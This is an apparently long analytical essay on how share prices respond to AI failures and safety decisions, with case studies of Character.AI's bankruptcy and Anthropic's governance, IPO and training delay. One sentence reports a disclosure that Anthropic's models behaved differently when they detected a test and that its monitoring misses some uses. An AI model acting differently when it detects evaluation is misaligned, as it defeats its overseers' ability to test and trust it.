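Researchers can reduce the noise by averaging many failures. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Shares in small companies fell more than shares in large ones, and recent failures had a stronger effect than older ones. Accuracy failures had the largest effect, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

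That order fits Alphabet's experience. Wrong answers make a product less valuable to the people who pay for it, while biased systems often harm people who never bought them, such as rejected job applicants. The types of failure may also have occurred at different kinds of company, which could explain part of the ranking. The finding about size matters for the most advanced models because most of their developers are very large or have very large backers. A $1 billion settlement equals half the value of a $2 billion company but a tiny fraction of Alphabet's value.

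*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger estimate, an average cumulative abnormal return (the sum of daily abnormal returns over the period studied) of −21.04%. Shares in the wider financial industry lost only 0.13% over three days.

The average loss of 21% comes from only five US firms, so a single collapse could account for most of it. For example, one firm that lost 85% and four that lost 5% each would produce the same average. The firms with AI incidents also had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than other firms, so some of them may have been in trouble already. For both reasons, the average is not a good basis for expecting the next bank with a faulty AI system to lose a fifth of its value.

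Research on computer security suggests more caution about both studies. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Marechal, Celeny and colleagues) examined incidents from 2012 to 2022 and, unlike earlier research, found no statistically significant abnormal return across the market after correcting for two common problems. Share prices become more volatile around an incident, so a standard test produces too many false positives. Returns at different companies also move together, so 100 incidents may provide much less evidence than 100 independent ones would. The second problem is especially likely with AI failures, which are concentrated in recent years and in a few industries.

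Some companies' shares can fall sharply even when the average reaction is near zero. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, found worse stock market reactions for firms that society expects to provide more data privacy, and in sectors more vulnerable to attack. Investors may expect customers and regulators to make those firms pay for more of the damage.

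Prices respond more clearly when AI threatens a company's own income. Teli, Rai and Lin, in *Abnormal Returns to Artificial Intelligence Patent Infringement Litigations*, found that lawsuits over AI patents bring more negative short-term returns than other patent suits. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined news about AI agents' abilities, including an event on February 24, 2026. Trading roughly doubled around that date both at technology services companies and in a comparison group, but prices fell most at the companies whose revenue the agents threatened most directly. The study was exploratory, and it covered competition from capable AI rather than AI failures.

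No published event study appears to test whether shares rise when a company announces a responsible AI policy or a safety commitment. Studies of AI announcements have mostly concerned investment. Kurter and Bhatti studied 138 investment announcements by 53 large UK companies between 2019 and 2023 in *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns*, and found a slightly positive return that was not statistically significant. Safety announcements would be harder to study because companies often publish them in long reports or alongside a new model, and investors may have expected them for months.

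### How a price can stay calm when the danger is large

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% chance of an accident that would do $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion. Even if a court ordered the company to pay for all of it, the company would go bankrupt after paying at most $1 trillion. Limited liability protects its shareholders from having to find the other $9 trillion:

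shareholders' expected loss = 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

everyone else's expected loss = 1% × $9 trillion = $90 billion

The company could remove the risk by spending $30 billion on safety. This would be well worth it for society, which would avoid $100 billion of expected harm. But shareholders would spend $30 billion to avoid an expected loss of $10 billion, so the share price should fall by about 2% when the company announces the plan.

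The share price would also respond weakly to bad news. If a leaked test showed that the chance of the accident was really 2%, the expected harm would rise by $100 billion, but the shares should fall by only about 1%, even if every investor fully understood the leak.

Shareholders lose even less if the company doesn't have to pay for all the harm it causes. Victims may be unable to prove which AI system hurt them, or the law may not make the developer liable. The table shows how much the shareholders of the $1 trillion company would lose if the accident happened.

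| Harm from the accident | The company is liable for all of it | The company is liable for a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $100 billion |
| $10 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |

Stricter liability would make a big difference in the first two rows but none in the last two, where the company is already bankrupt. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Governments sometimes deal with it by requiring companies to buy insurance, because a careful company then pays a lower premium every year. An insurer might cover $100 billion of harm from AI, but it could not cover $10 trillion.

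Fear of regulation or lost customers could still move the share price after a near miss, but only if people find out about it. An accident that does little visible damage, or that the company keeps quiet, may have no effect.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, which let users chat with AI characters, came much closer than Alphabet or Meta to bearing the full cost of harming its users. The family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in 2024, sued the company that October, and other families followed. The company settled multiple lawsuits early in 2026 (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026.

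Character.AI's venture investors were bought out at a profit two months before Setzer's family sued. In 2023 the company was valued at $1 billion after a $150 million funding round led by the venture firm a16z. In August 2024 Google hired the founders, licensed the technology and bought out the venture investors at a valuation of around $2.5 billion, according to Axios' *Google's deal for Character.AI is about fundraising fatigue* (2024). The investors reportedly got $88 a share, which SiliconANGLE (2024) put at about 2.5 times the price in the last round.

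Anyone who still held Character.AI shares in 2026 probably lost nearly everything. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports a winning bid of over $32 million for the company's platform and $20 million from Disney, mainly for a license to its technology. Together, these amounts are about 2% of the company's 2024 valuation. Creditors are paid before shareholders in a bankruptcy, and Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

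Character.ai's chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed the company's bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company said in court filings that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but that the business was unsustainable even without them, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026).

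Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarizes figures that 404 Media took from Adams' declaration to the court. From January to August 2026, Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. At that rate of spending, it would have lost more than $4 million even in its best month, before legal costs.

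The deaths may have cost the company more than legal bills. 404 Media reported in May 2026 that Character.AI had added filters, content restrictions and intrusive age checks, and that users were complaining. It attributed the changes to a mixture of poor economics and regulation that followed accusations about users' deaths. Some of the lost revenue may therefore be due to safety problems, but the company had also moved to cheaper AI models to save money, and users disliked those too.

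The lawsuits may have done the most damage by deterring new investors. Many AI companies lose far more than Character.AI's $8 million to $9 million a month and survive by raising money. Koebler argues that these companies differ from Character.AI in their access to cash, since OpenAI and Anthropic keep finding new investors, while Google and Meta can pay for AI with advertising revenue. A startup facing lawsuits over teenagers' deaths would have had a hard time raising money. Character.AI had also lost its founders and more than two dozen researchers to Google before the first of these lawsuits, so investors had other reasons to stay away.

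The safety failures probably brought the bankruptcy forward and made a rescue less likely, but the company would have needed one anyway. Google or Meta could have paid the same legal costs out of advertising revenue.

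## Anthropic's funding and stock market listing

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold almost $118 billion of new shares in November 2026 after warning buyers that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). No other leading developer promotes a safety mission to investors so openly. Its shareholders' behaviour should therefore be a good test of whether investors will pay for restraint, although the company's very rapid growth gives them another reason to buy.

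### The private rounds

Seven former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, lists Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz among the early funders. Both had made fortunes in technology and donated heavily to causes including AI safety, so their support is weak evidence of what ordinary investors wanted.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX once held about 8% of Anthropic. Its bankruptcy estate sold the stake to institutional buyers in 2024, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The estate had to raise as much as it could for creditors, so it had no reason to prefer buyers who cared about safety.

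Amazon and Google provided much of the later funding. Augment puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, some of it payable only if Anthropic reaches certain milestones. The New York Times reported in March 2025, based on court documents, that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could own no more than 15%, and had no votes or board seats. Both companies still hold non-voting stock, but they have leverage as suppliers because Anthropic trains and runs its models on their computers.

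In early February 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. On May 28 it announced another $65 billion in investment at a valuation of $965 billion, putting it ahead of OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of the new money, and the memory chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix took part. The $965 billion includes the new investment, so these investors valued the company itself at $900 billion, about 2.4 times as much as in February.

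### Two decisions in February 2026

Between those two rounds, Anthropic gave up business on principle and, in a separate decision, loosened its safety policy.

Anthropic prohibits customers from using Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to remove these safeguards for the Pentagon. The Defense Department responded in late February by labeling the company a supply chain risk, which effectively blacklisted it. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* reports that Anthropic sued and that a judge let the blacklisting go ahead.

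Around the same time, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development, even if its rivals did not, if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Parallax's *the trust*, an anonymous essay, dates the change to February 24. It also argues that fixed limits of this kind give a company a reason to misreport how close it is to reaching them. But investors stand to lose much less if a company promises to stop only if its rivals do too.

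By May, investors were paying more than twice as much for the company. Those who disliked the Pentagon decision may have liked the new pause policy, or vice versa, and the valuation combines their reactions to both. It also reflects Anthropic's annualized revenue, which rose from $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the start of June. The May round shows that neither decision stopped investors from buying, but not whether either one raised or lowered the price.

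### Who controls the company

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only Class A. The table draws on the cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
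|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On certain limited matters | No |
| F | The founders' company, which has the only share | 50.1% of the total on most matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

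Public shareholders can attend the annual meeting, vote and, while Rule 14a-8 remains in force, file proposals, but they can't win a vote that the founders oppose. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that Class A holders generally can't affect an outcome "regardless of how they vote". A proposal supported by 20% of Class A votes would show about 10% support in the published result. Someone who first bought shares in the offering can't file a proposal until November 2027, because the rule requires at least a year's ownership.

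If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

Anthropic's founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly 9% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still at least 50.1% of the votes. The founders of Alphabet and Meta would lose far more money if a decision hurt the share price. Anthropic's founders will therefore be freer to accept a loss for the sake of safety, and equally free to take risks that other shareholders oppose.

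The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its existing shareholders to approve this arrangement. They evidently agreed, since the Class F share appears in the prospectus. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the purpose was to help insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure. The vote isn't strong evidence that investors wanted a safer company, because approving the change also brought them closer to a listing in which they could sell their shares.

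The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, one of which is empty. Its four trustees, who are meant to have no financial stake in Anthropic, are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a Harvard physicist. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust made up a majority of its board. Business ethics professor Ewan Kingston judged, from what he knew of the trust's influence, that it only "kinda" elects a majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the trustees' backgrounds support his view.

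Investors used to have more power over the trust. In June, Fortune (2026) described an academic paper that identified a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of Anthropic's investors end the arrangement. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can now overrule the trust if they act together. Public shareholders can't remove the trust if they think it is too cautious, and they can do little to protect it if they value its caution.

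Outside investors will also find it very hard to enforce the trust's terms in court. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, found that an outside investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year before suing, and keep that stake throughout the case. Even if only half of Anthropic's roughly 18 billion shares counted as relevant voting shares, a 10% stake would cost about $75 billion at the offering price.

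### What a public benefit corporation owes its shareholders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Gadinis (2026) cites a July 2026 Delaware ruling, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, which contrasts this duty with that of directors of ordinary corporations, who must focus solely on shareholders' wealth.

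The difference affects how directors could justify delaying a model. Alphabet's directors would have to connect the delay to Alphabet's own long-term value. Anthropic's directors could openly accept a loss to protect other people, as long as they had weighed the cost to shareholders. Anthropic's directors have less freedom than OpenAI's, who must consider only the mission on safety questions.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Under Delaware law, the plaintiffs in a suit against a listed company must together own 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, which a small fund could afford. People whom an unsafe model might harm cannot sue under this rule unless they own enough stock.

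A shareholder could use the rule to argue that directors had neglected safety or profits, but neither argument is likely to succeed. Directors meet the standard if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. The law therefore allows Anthropic's board to put safety first in a particular case but almost never requires it to.

Decisions about releasing a model start with management. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for testing and releasing models, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks. Sharma considers these rules substantive, but wants investors to ask whether the rules can withstand the financial pressure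 of a delay. He suggests that boards have the finance chief estimate the financial effects of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch.

### What the prospectus told investors

Anthropic warned prospective investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and affect revenue growth. It also disclosed that it had once delayed training a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its defenses against theft, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). In an opening letter, the founders described holding back their most capable model until they had built satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors".

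Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders can't later claim they were misled. So the general warning about slower growth is weak evidence that Anthropic expects to slow down. The training delay and the held-back model are stronger evidence, because the company had already accepted those setbacks.

Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus makes Anthropic look too much like a normal company. He found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Gadinis points to franker disclosures, in which Anthropic told investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test and that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of them. The prospectus gave close readers a fair account of the problems, but less information about how much revenue the company would give up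 to fix them.

Anthropic also gave 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the total, to its own Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Investors can estimate this cost much more easily than the cost of a future delay, because it reduces every other shareholder's stake by a known amount.

The pressure to move fast may come less from shareholders than from Anthropic's spending commitments. EconoTimes reports that the prospectus shows $900.9 billion in committed infrastructure spending, against $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The founders can ignore a shareholder vote, but the company has to pay for the computing power it has ordered. However, Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the listing, and the company expected to net about $117 billion from it. Together, these would cover more than a quarter of the commitments.

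### Calls to slow down before the sale

Amodei published an essay in September 2026 calling on the AI industry to slow the improvement of its most advanced models. AI-related shares fell on the next trading day, but Anthropic had no listed shares, so its own investors' reaction is unknown. Randall contrasts the essay with the company's spending. In the 11 months to August, Anthropic had agreed to buy $517 billion of computing capacity.

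Reuters later reported that Anthropic was weighing a faster model release while prospective investors questioned its lead. If the report is right, these investors were worried about Anthropic falling behind, and there is no comparable report of them asking for a slower pace. The timing alone doesn't show that their doubts led the company to consider speeding up. Mowshowitz writes that people disliked several of Anthropic's recent models and that a rival OpenAI model was impressive, so Anthropic had good commercial reasons to hurry even without pressure from investors.

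According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus presented a slower pace as something the whole industry would have to adopt. Amodei had also proposed outside scrutiny, and on that the company acted alone. In October, it gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the kind of access its own employees have.

A few investors urged caution. In October Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, urged Anthropic to pause its listing until it had dealt with concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development (Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*). Levine, who oversees pension funds with $330 billion in assets, warned that a catastrophic safety failure after the listing could badly damage the share price, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026). SOC Investment Group, the union-backed group behind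 the spending proposals at Amazon and Alphabet, also urged caution in a letter.

Levine had asked for actual restraint, which none of the AI proposals at Alphabet or Amazon had requested. He had almost no leverage. The city's exposure to Anthropic was less than $10 million, according to a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*. That is about 0.003% of the pension funds' assets. Anthropic published its prospectus ten days after news of his letter.

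The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from AI, organized a harsher public statement on November 18, the day Anthropic set its share price. The statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite the February decision on pauses. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24.

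The statement casts doubt on any "safety premium", because investors might be paying for a reputation that many experts think Anthropic doesn't deserve. The statement had no obvious effect on the sale. By the time it appeared, large investors had been studying the company for weeks, and anyone who read the prospectus already knew that Anthropic was a leading developer of the technology it warns about.

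### The offering and the first week

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78 (Anthropic, 2026). The company and a few existing shareholders sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, breaking the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June. The banks then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, bringing the total to $93.5 billion. In a separate private sale, seven technology companies bought $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price (Anthropic, 2026). News reports give the size of the sale as $81 billion, $93.5 billion or $119.5 billion, depending on whether they include the banks' purchase and the private sale.

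The seven private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All of them profit when AI developers buy more chips or computing power, so their purchases are poor evidence that they value restraint. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google's purchase of about $10 billion reduced the financing Anthropic could later request from Google by the same amount.

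Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 and opened 34% above the offering price, while the S&P 500 was heading for its sixth daily loss in a row. The shares fell 8.5% the next day to close at $88.91, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%* (2026). That implies a first-day close of about $97.

The IPO price of $83 a share gave Anthropic a fully diluted value of about $1.5 trillion, according to Axios figures cited in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). That value implies about 18 billion shares, including those the company has promised but not yet issued, such as shares owed to staff. Some published market values are lower because they count only existing shares. The table uses the fully diluted count.

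| Point in trading | Share price | Change from $83 | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering, November 18 | $83.00 | – | $1.5 trillion |
| First trade, November 19 | About $111 | +34% | $2.0 trillion |
| Close, November 19 | About $97 | +17% | $1.8 trillion |
| Close, November 20 | $88.91 | +7% | $1.6 trillion |
| Low, November 25 | $73.85 | −11% | $1.3 trillion |

An investor who bought at the first trade and sold at the low lost about a third of their money in less than a week. Neither the jump nor the fall followed any known change in Anthropic's safety policy. The company did not announce its training delay until November 30, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

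First-day price jumps are common because companies and their banks often set the offering price a little low to make sure every share sells. At the first day's closing price, the shares in the public offering were worth about $16 billion more than their buyers had paid. The offering covered only about 6% of the fully diluted shares, so the people who set the early market price held a small part of the company.

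### Discount or premium

Anthropic's structure may lower its share price. Its directors can put other people's interests ahead of profit, so they could delay or restrict a lucrative model. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June that the company's public benefit status could lead some investors to value the stock less, especially if another dispute like the one with the Pentagon drew attention to it. Shareholders who disagree with the directors can't replace the founders or a majority of the board, so investors might pay less for each share.

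Before Anthropic published its prospectus, PitchBook (2026), a firm that tracks private companies, gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 and said the filing could move it to anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, the widest range of any item on its scorecard. The open questions included whether the founders would get control and whether the trust would keep its role.

Unequal voting rights have not generally hurt investors in technology companies. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's data on listings since 1980. Technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of very promising companies can insist on keeping control, so the better returns may be due to the quality of the companies rather than their voting rules. Few of those companies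 had a board that could choose safety over profit.

One argument for a premium is that safety spending could bring in revenue. Gadinis notes that Anthropic's biggest clients are enterprises, including banks, insurers and drugmakers, which pay for trust and predictability. For a bank that lets an AI system act on its accounts, a model that rarely does anything unexpected is a better product.

In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes calls misbehaving AI a real investment risk that could lead to lawsuits, stricter regulation or a loss of customers' trust. Because safety is central to Anthropic's brand, he thinks the company should have more to tell investors about this risk than almost any other AI company. He also tells investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models.

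This premium would cover only safety that customers notice. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data, but it gains little extra from testing whether the model could help a stranger build a biological weapon. The expected cost to shareholders of a worldwide disaster is also too small to affect the share price much. Anthropic's shares could therefore carry a large premium for reliability and still be discounted for its precautions against catastrophe.

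Safe Superintelligence offers a comparison because it raised money without having customers. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman at OpenAI, co-founded the company in June 2024 and promised to build only a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. It raised $1 billion that September at a reported valuation of $5 billion, and about $2 billion more in April 2025 at a reported $32 billion. It had no product or revenue at either time.

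Investors were willing to back a company that had ruled out earning money from early products, but they may have invested because of Sutskever, one of the best-known researchers in the field. In July 2025, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion for Thinking Machines Lab, which also had no product yet but had not ruled out earning money from early ones. A famous founder seems to be enough to raise billions, so Safe Superintelligence's funding is weak evidence that investors pay a premium for safety.

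Anthropic's growth is the main obstacle to measuring a discount or premium in its valuation. The table compares its valuation with its annualized revenue. The November revenue figure is four times the $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz gives for the third quarter, so it understates sales if they kept rising after that quarter.

| Date in 2026 | Valuation | Revenue at an annual rate | Valuation divided by revenue |
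|---|---|---|---|
| February | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November offering | $1.5 trillion | $67 billion | 22 |

Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled in nine months, but investors paid less per dollar of revenue in November than in February. That could be a discount for the Pentagon dispute, the founders' control or anything else that happened in between. It could also be a normal result of growth, since a company with $67 billion of revenue can't keep tripling it for long.

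The price expected before the listing is no better as a benchmark. Anthropic had considered a valuation of around $2 trillion, which Rolfes calculated as 31 times its revenue in July, but it settled for a quarter less. In the meantime, it had reported that revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing for Anthropic. He estimates from prediction markets that the news lowered the company's expected value by about 4%.

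Small changes in expected growth have a large effect on the price. If revenue grew by 45% a quarter for another year, it would reach 4.4 times its current level:

1.45 × 1.45 × 1.45 × 1.45 = 4.4

At 35% a quarter, revenue would reach only 3.3 times that level, or 25% less. Suppose investors applied a 5% discount because of the trust and the founders' votes. If they instead expected quarterly growth to be about two percentage points lower, their forecast of next year's revenue would also fall by about 5%, and investors' growth forecasts could easily differ by more than two points.

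There is no ideal comparison, which would be a company with the same products and growth as Anthropic but ordinary directors and shareholder votes. OpenAI was reportedly seeking a private valuation of $1.25 trillion in December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), but its nonprofit also has strong safety powers on paper. SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, which markets a less restricted chatbot, but its share price depends heavily on rockets and satellites.

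## Anthropic's training delay and its share price

The share price's move on the day of an announcement can show investors' attitude to caution more directly than Anthropic's valuation can. On November 30, 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic said it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks for safety reasons. The shares closed up 15.86% that day, at $106.45.

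Anthropic's training delay comes closer to testing how the market reacts to restraint than Google's pause of Gemini's image generation or OpenAI's postponed listing, because Anthropic chose the delay, gave safety as the reason and had a public share price. But other news came out the same day, and the shares were too new for anyone to know how much they normally move.

### What Anthropic promised

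*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced the delay alongside a proposal for federal AI legislation. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining the model in November and will now start in January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns general abilities from large amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy, and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

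Anthropic also made other sacrifices. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026), the company had moved dozens of technical staff into alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from teams that build and run its models, and planned to move more than 100 others, including several of its most senior team leads. Amodei said the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

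These promises leave Anthropic a lot of freedom. Its other research continues during the delay. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic will judge for itself whether it has made enough progress by January. Amodei called the measures "first steps" that the company hopes to formalize over time. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

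Outsiders can't easily check that the delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would expose a fake pause. Investors knew little more than these commenters did, so some may have doubted that Anthropic was giving anything up.

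### The event study

Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before the announcement, far too few to estimate alpha and beta, so the calculation starts with an alpha of zero and a beta of one. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026):

abnormal return = 15.86% − 1.45% = 14.41%

정 (2026) reports in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* that Anthropic's market value rose by $190 billion that day to $1.42 trillion. The company was therefore worth about $1.23 trillion on Friday, and the abnormal return was about $177 billion.

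A beta of one is probably too low, since AI shares have recently swung much more than the market. With an assumed beta of 2, the result is:

abnormal return = 15.86% − (2 × 1.45%) = 12.96%

The choice of beta matters little because the Nasdaq moved so little. The Nasdaq's move could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic's beta were about 11.

However, a broad index may be the wrong comparison, because many technology companies did much better than the market that day. The closing figures in the table come from 정 and from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026).

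| Comparison | Change on November 30 | Anthropic's rise minus this change |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | +0.65% | 15.2 points |
| Nasdaq Composite | +1.45% | 14.4 points |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | +2.74% | 13.1 points |
| Micron (memory chips) | +6.73% | 9.1 points |
| Alphabet | +7.35% | 8.5 points |
| Palo Alto Networks (cybersecurity) | +10.14% | 5.7 points |

A single company is a poor benchmark because its own news can also move its share price. Alphabet, for example, rose after the investment bank Jefferies ranked its Gemini Neon model among the best. Still, gains of 7% to 10% were not rare among technology companies that day. 24/7 Wall St. reported that CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, was up 10.9% in midafternoon. Anthropic had been up about 12% about an hour earlier.

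### Compared with normal daily swings

Anthropic had six closing prices before November 30, which give five daily returns. The shares fell 8.5% on November 20 and rose 10.98% on Friday, November 27. ABC News reports that they rose $14.57 on Monday, November 30, so Friday's close was $91.88 and the close before that was about $82.79. The shares therefore fell 6.9%, from $88.91 to $82.79, over the three trading days between the November 20 and November 27 moves.

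The calmest path that fits these prices is an even fall of about 2.35% on each of the three days. That gives a lower limit for the typical daily swing:

√[(8.5² + 11.0² + 3 × 2.35²) ÷ 5] = 6.5%

The true figure is probably higher, since the shares dropped as low as $73.85 on November 25 before recovering that same day.

The usual threshold for significance is about twice the typical swing, or 13% here. But five returns give only a rough estimate of the typical swing, and the standard correction for such a small sample raises the threshold to about 2.6 times the swing, or 17%. Anthropic's abnormal return was 13% to 14.4%. The stock was so new and volatile that even a one-day gain of $177 billion was not statistically significant.

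The same volatility could have hidden a fall in the share price caused by the delay. A 5% drop, or about $60 billion of Anthropic's value, would have been smaller than an ordinary day's movement.

### Whether the delay was news

Investors may already have known about the six-week delay, because Anthropic's prospectus had mentioned delaying a model's training for more than a month. The two could be the same delay, since their lengths are consistent and both concern pretraining and are partly about protecting the weights.

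The timing suggests that the two delays were separate. EconoTimes reported the prospectus disclosure in the past tense on November 19, when a training run due to start in November could not have been more than a month late. But the prospectus might have described a postponement that Anthropic had already scheduled, so the two accounts don't settle the question.

In either case, the announcement was less of a surprise than it looked. If the delays were the same, anyone who had read the prospectus knew the main fact before the shares started trading, and only details such as the January date, the staff moves and the 14-day wait were new. If they were separate, investors had bought shares in a company they knew was willing to delay training, so the price would already have reflected some of their reaction, good or bad.

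### The order of events

Lotz (2026) reported the delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* at 9:07 a.m. New York time, before the market opened. Rumors that an AI company had found a way to break widely used encryption had been spreading all weekend. On Monday Reuters reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement on the subject. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic prepares post-quantum encryption announcement amid cybersecurity concerns, sources say* (2026) was online by 11:07 a.m.

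The table combines these times with prices from ABC News, Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO's Federal AI Proposal* (2026). EconoTimes calls $102.32 the closing price, but it published that figure more than two hours before trading ended.

| New York time | News | Share price | Change since Friday | Portion of the day's rise |
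|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend | Encryption rumors spread | $91.88 (Friday's close) | – | – |
| 9:07 a.m. | First report of the delay listed here | Market closed | – | – |
| 9:30 a.m. | Trading opens | $96.63 | +5.2% | 33% |
| By 10:33 a.m. | | About $98 | About +7% | 44% |
| By 11:07 a.m. | Encryption report in circulation | – | – | – |
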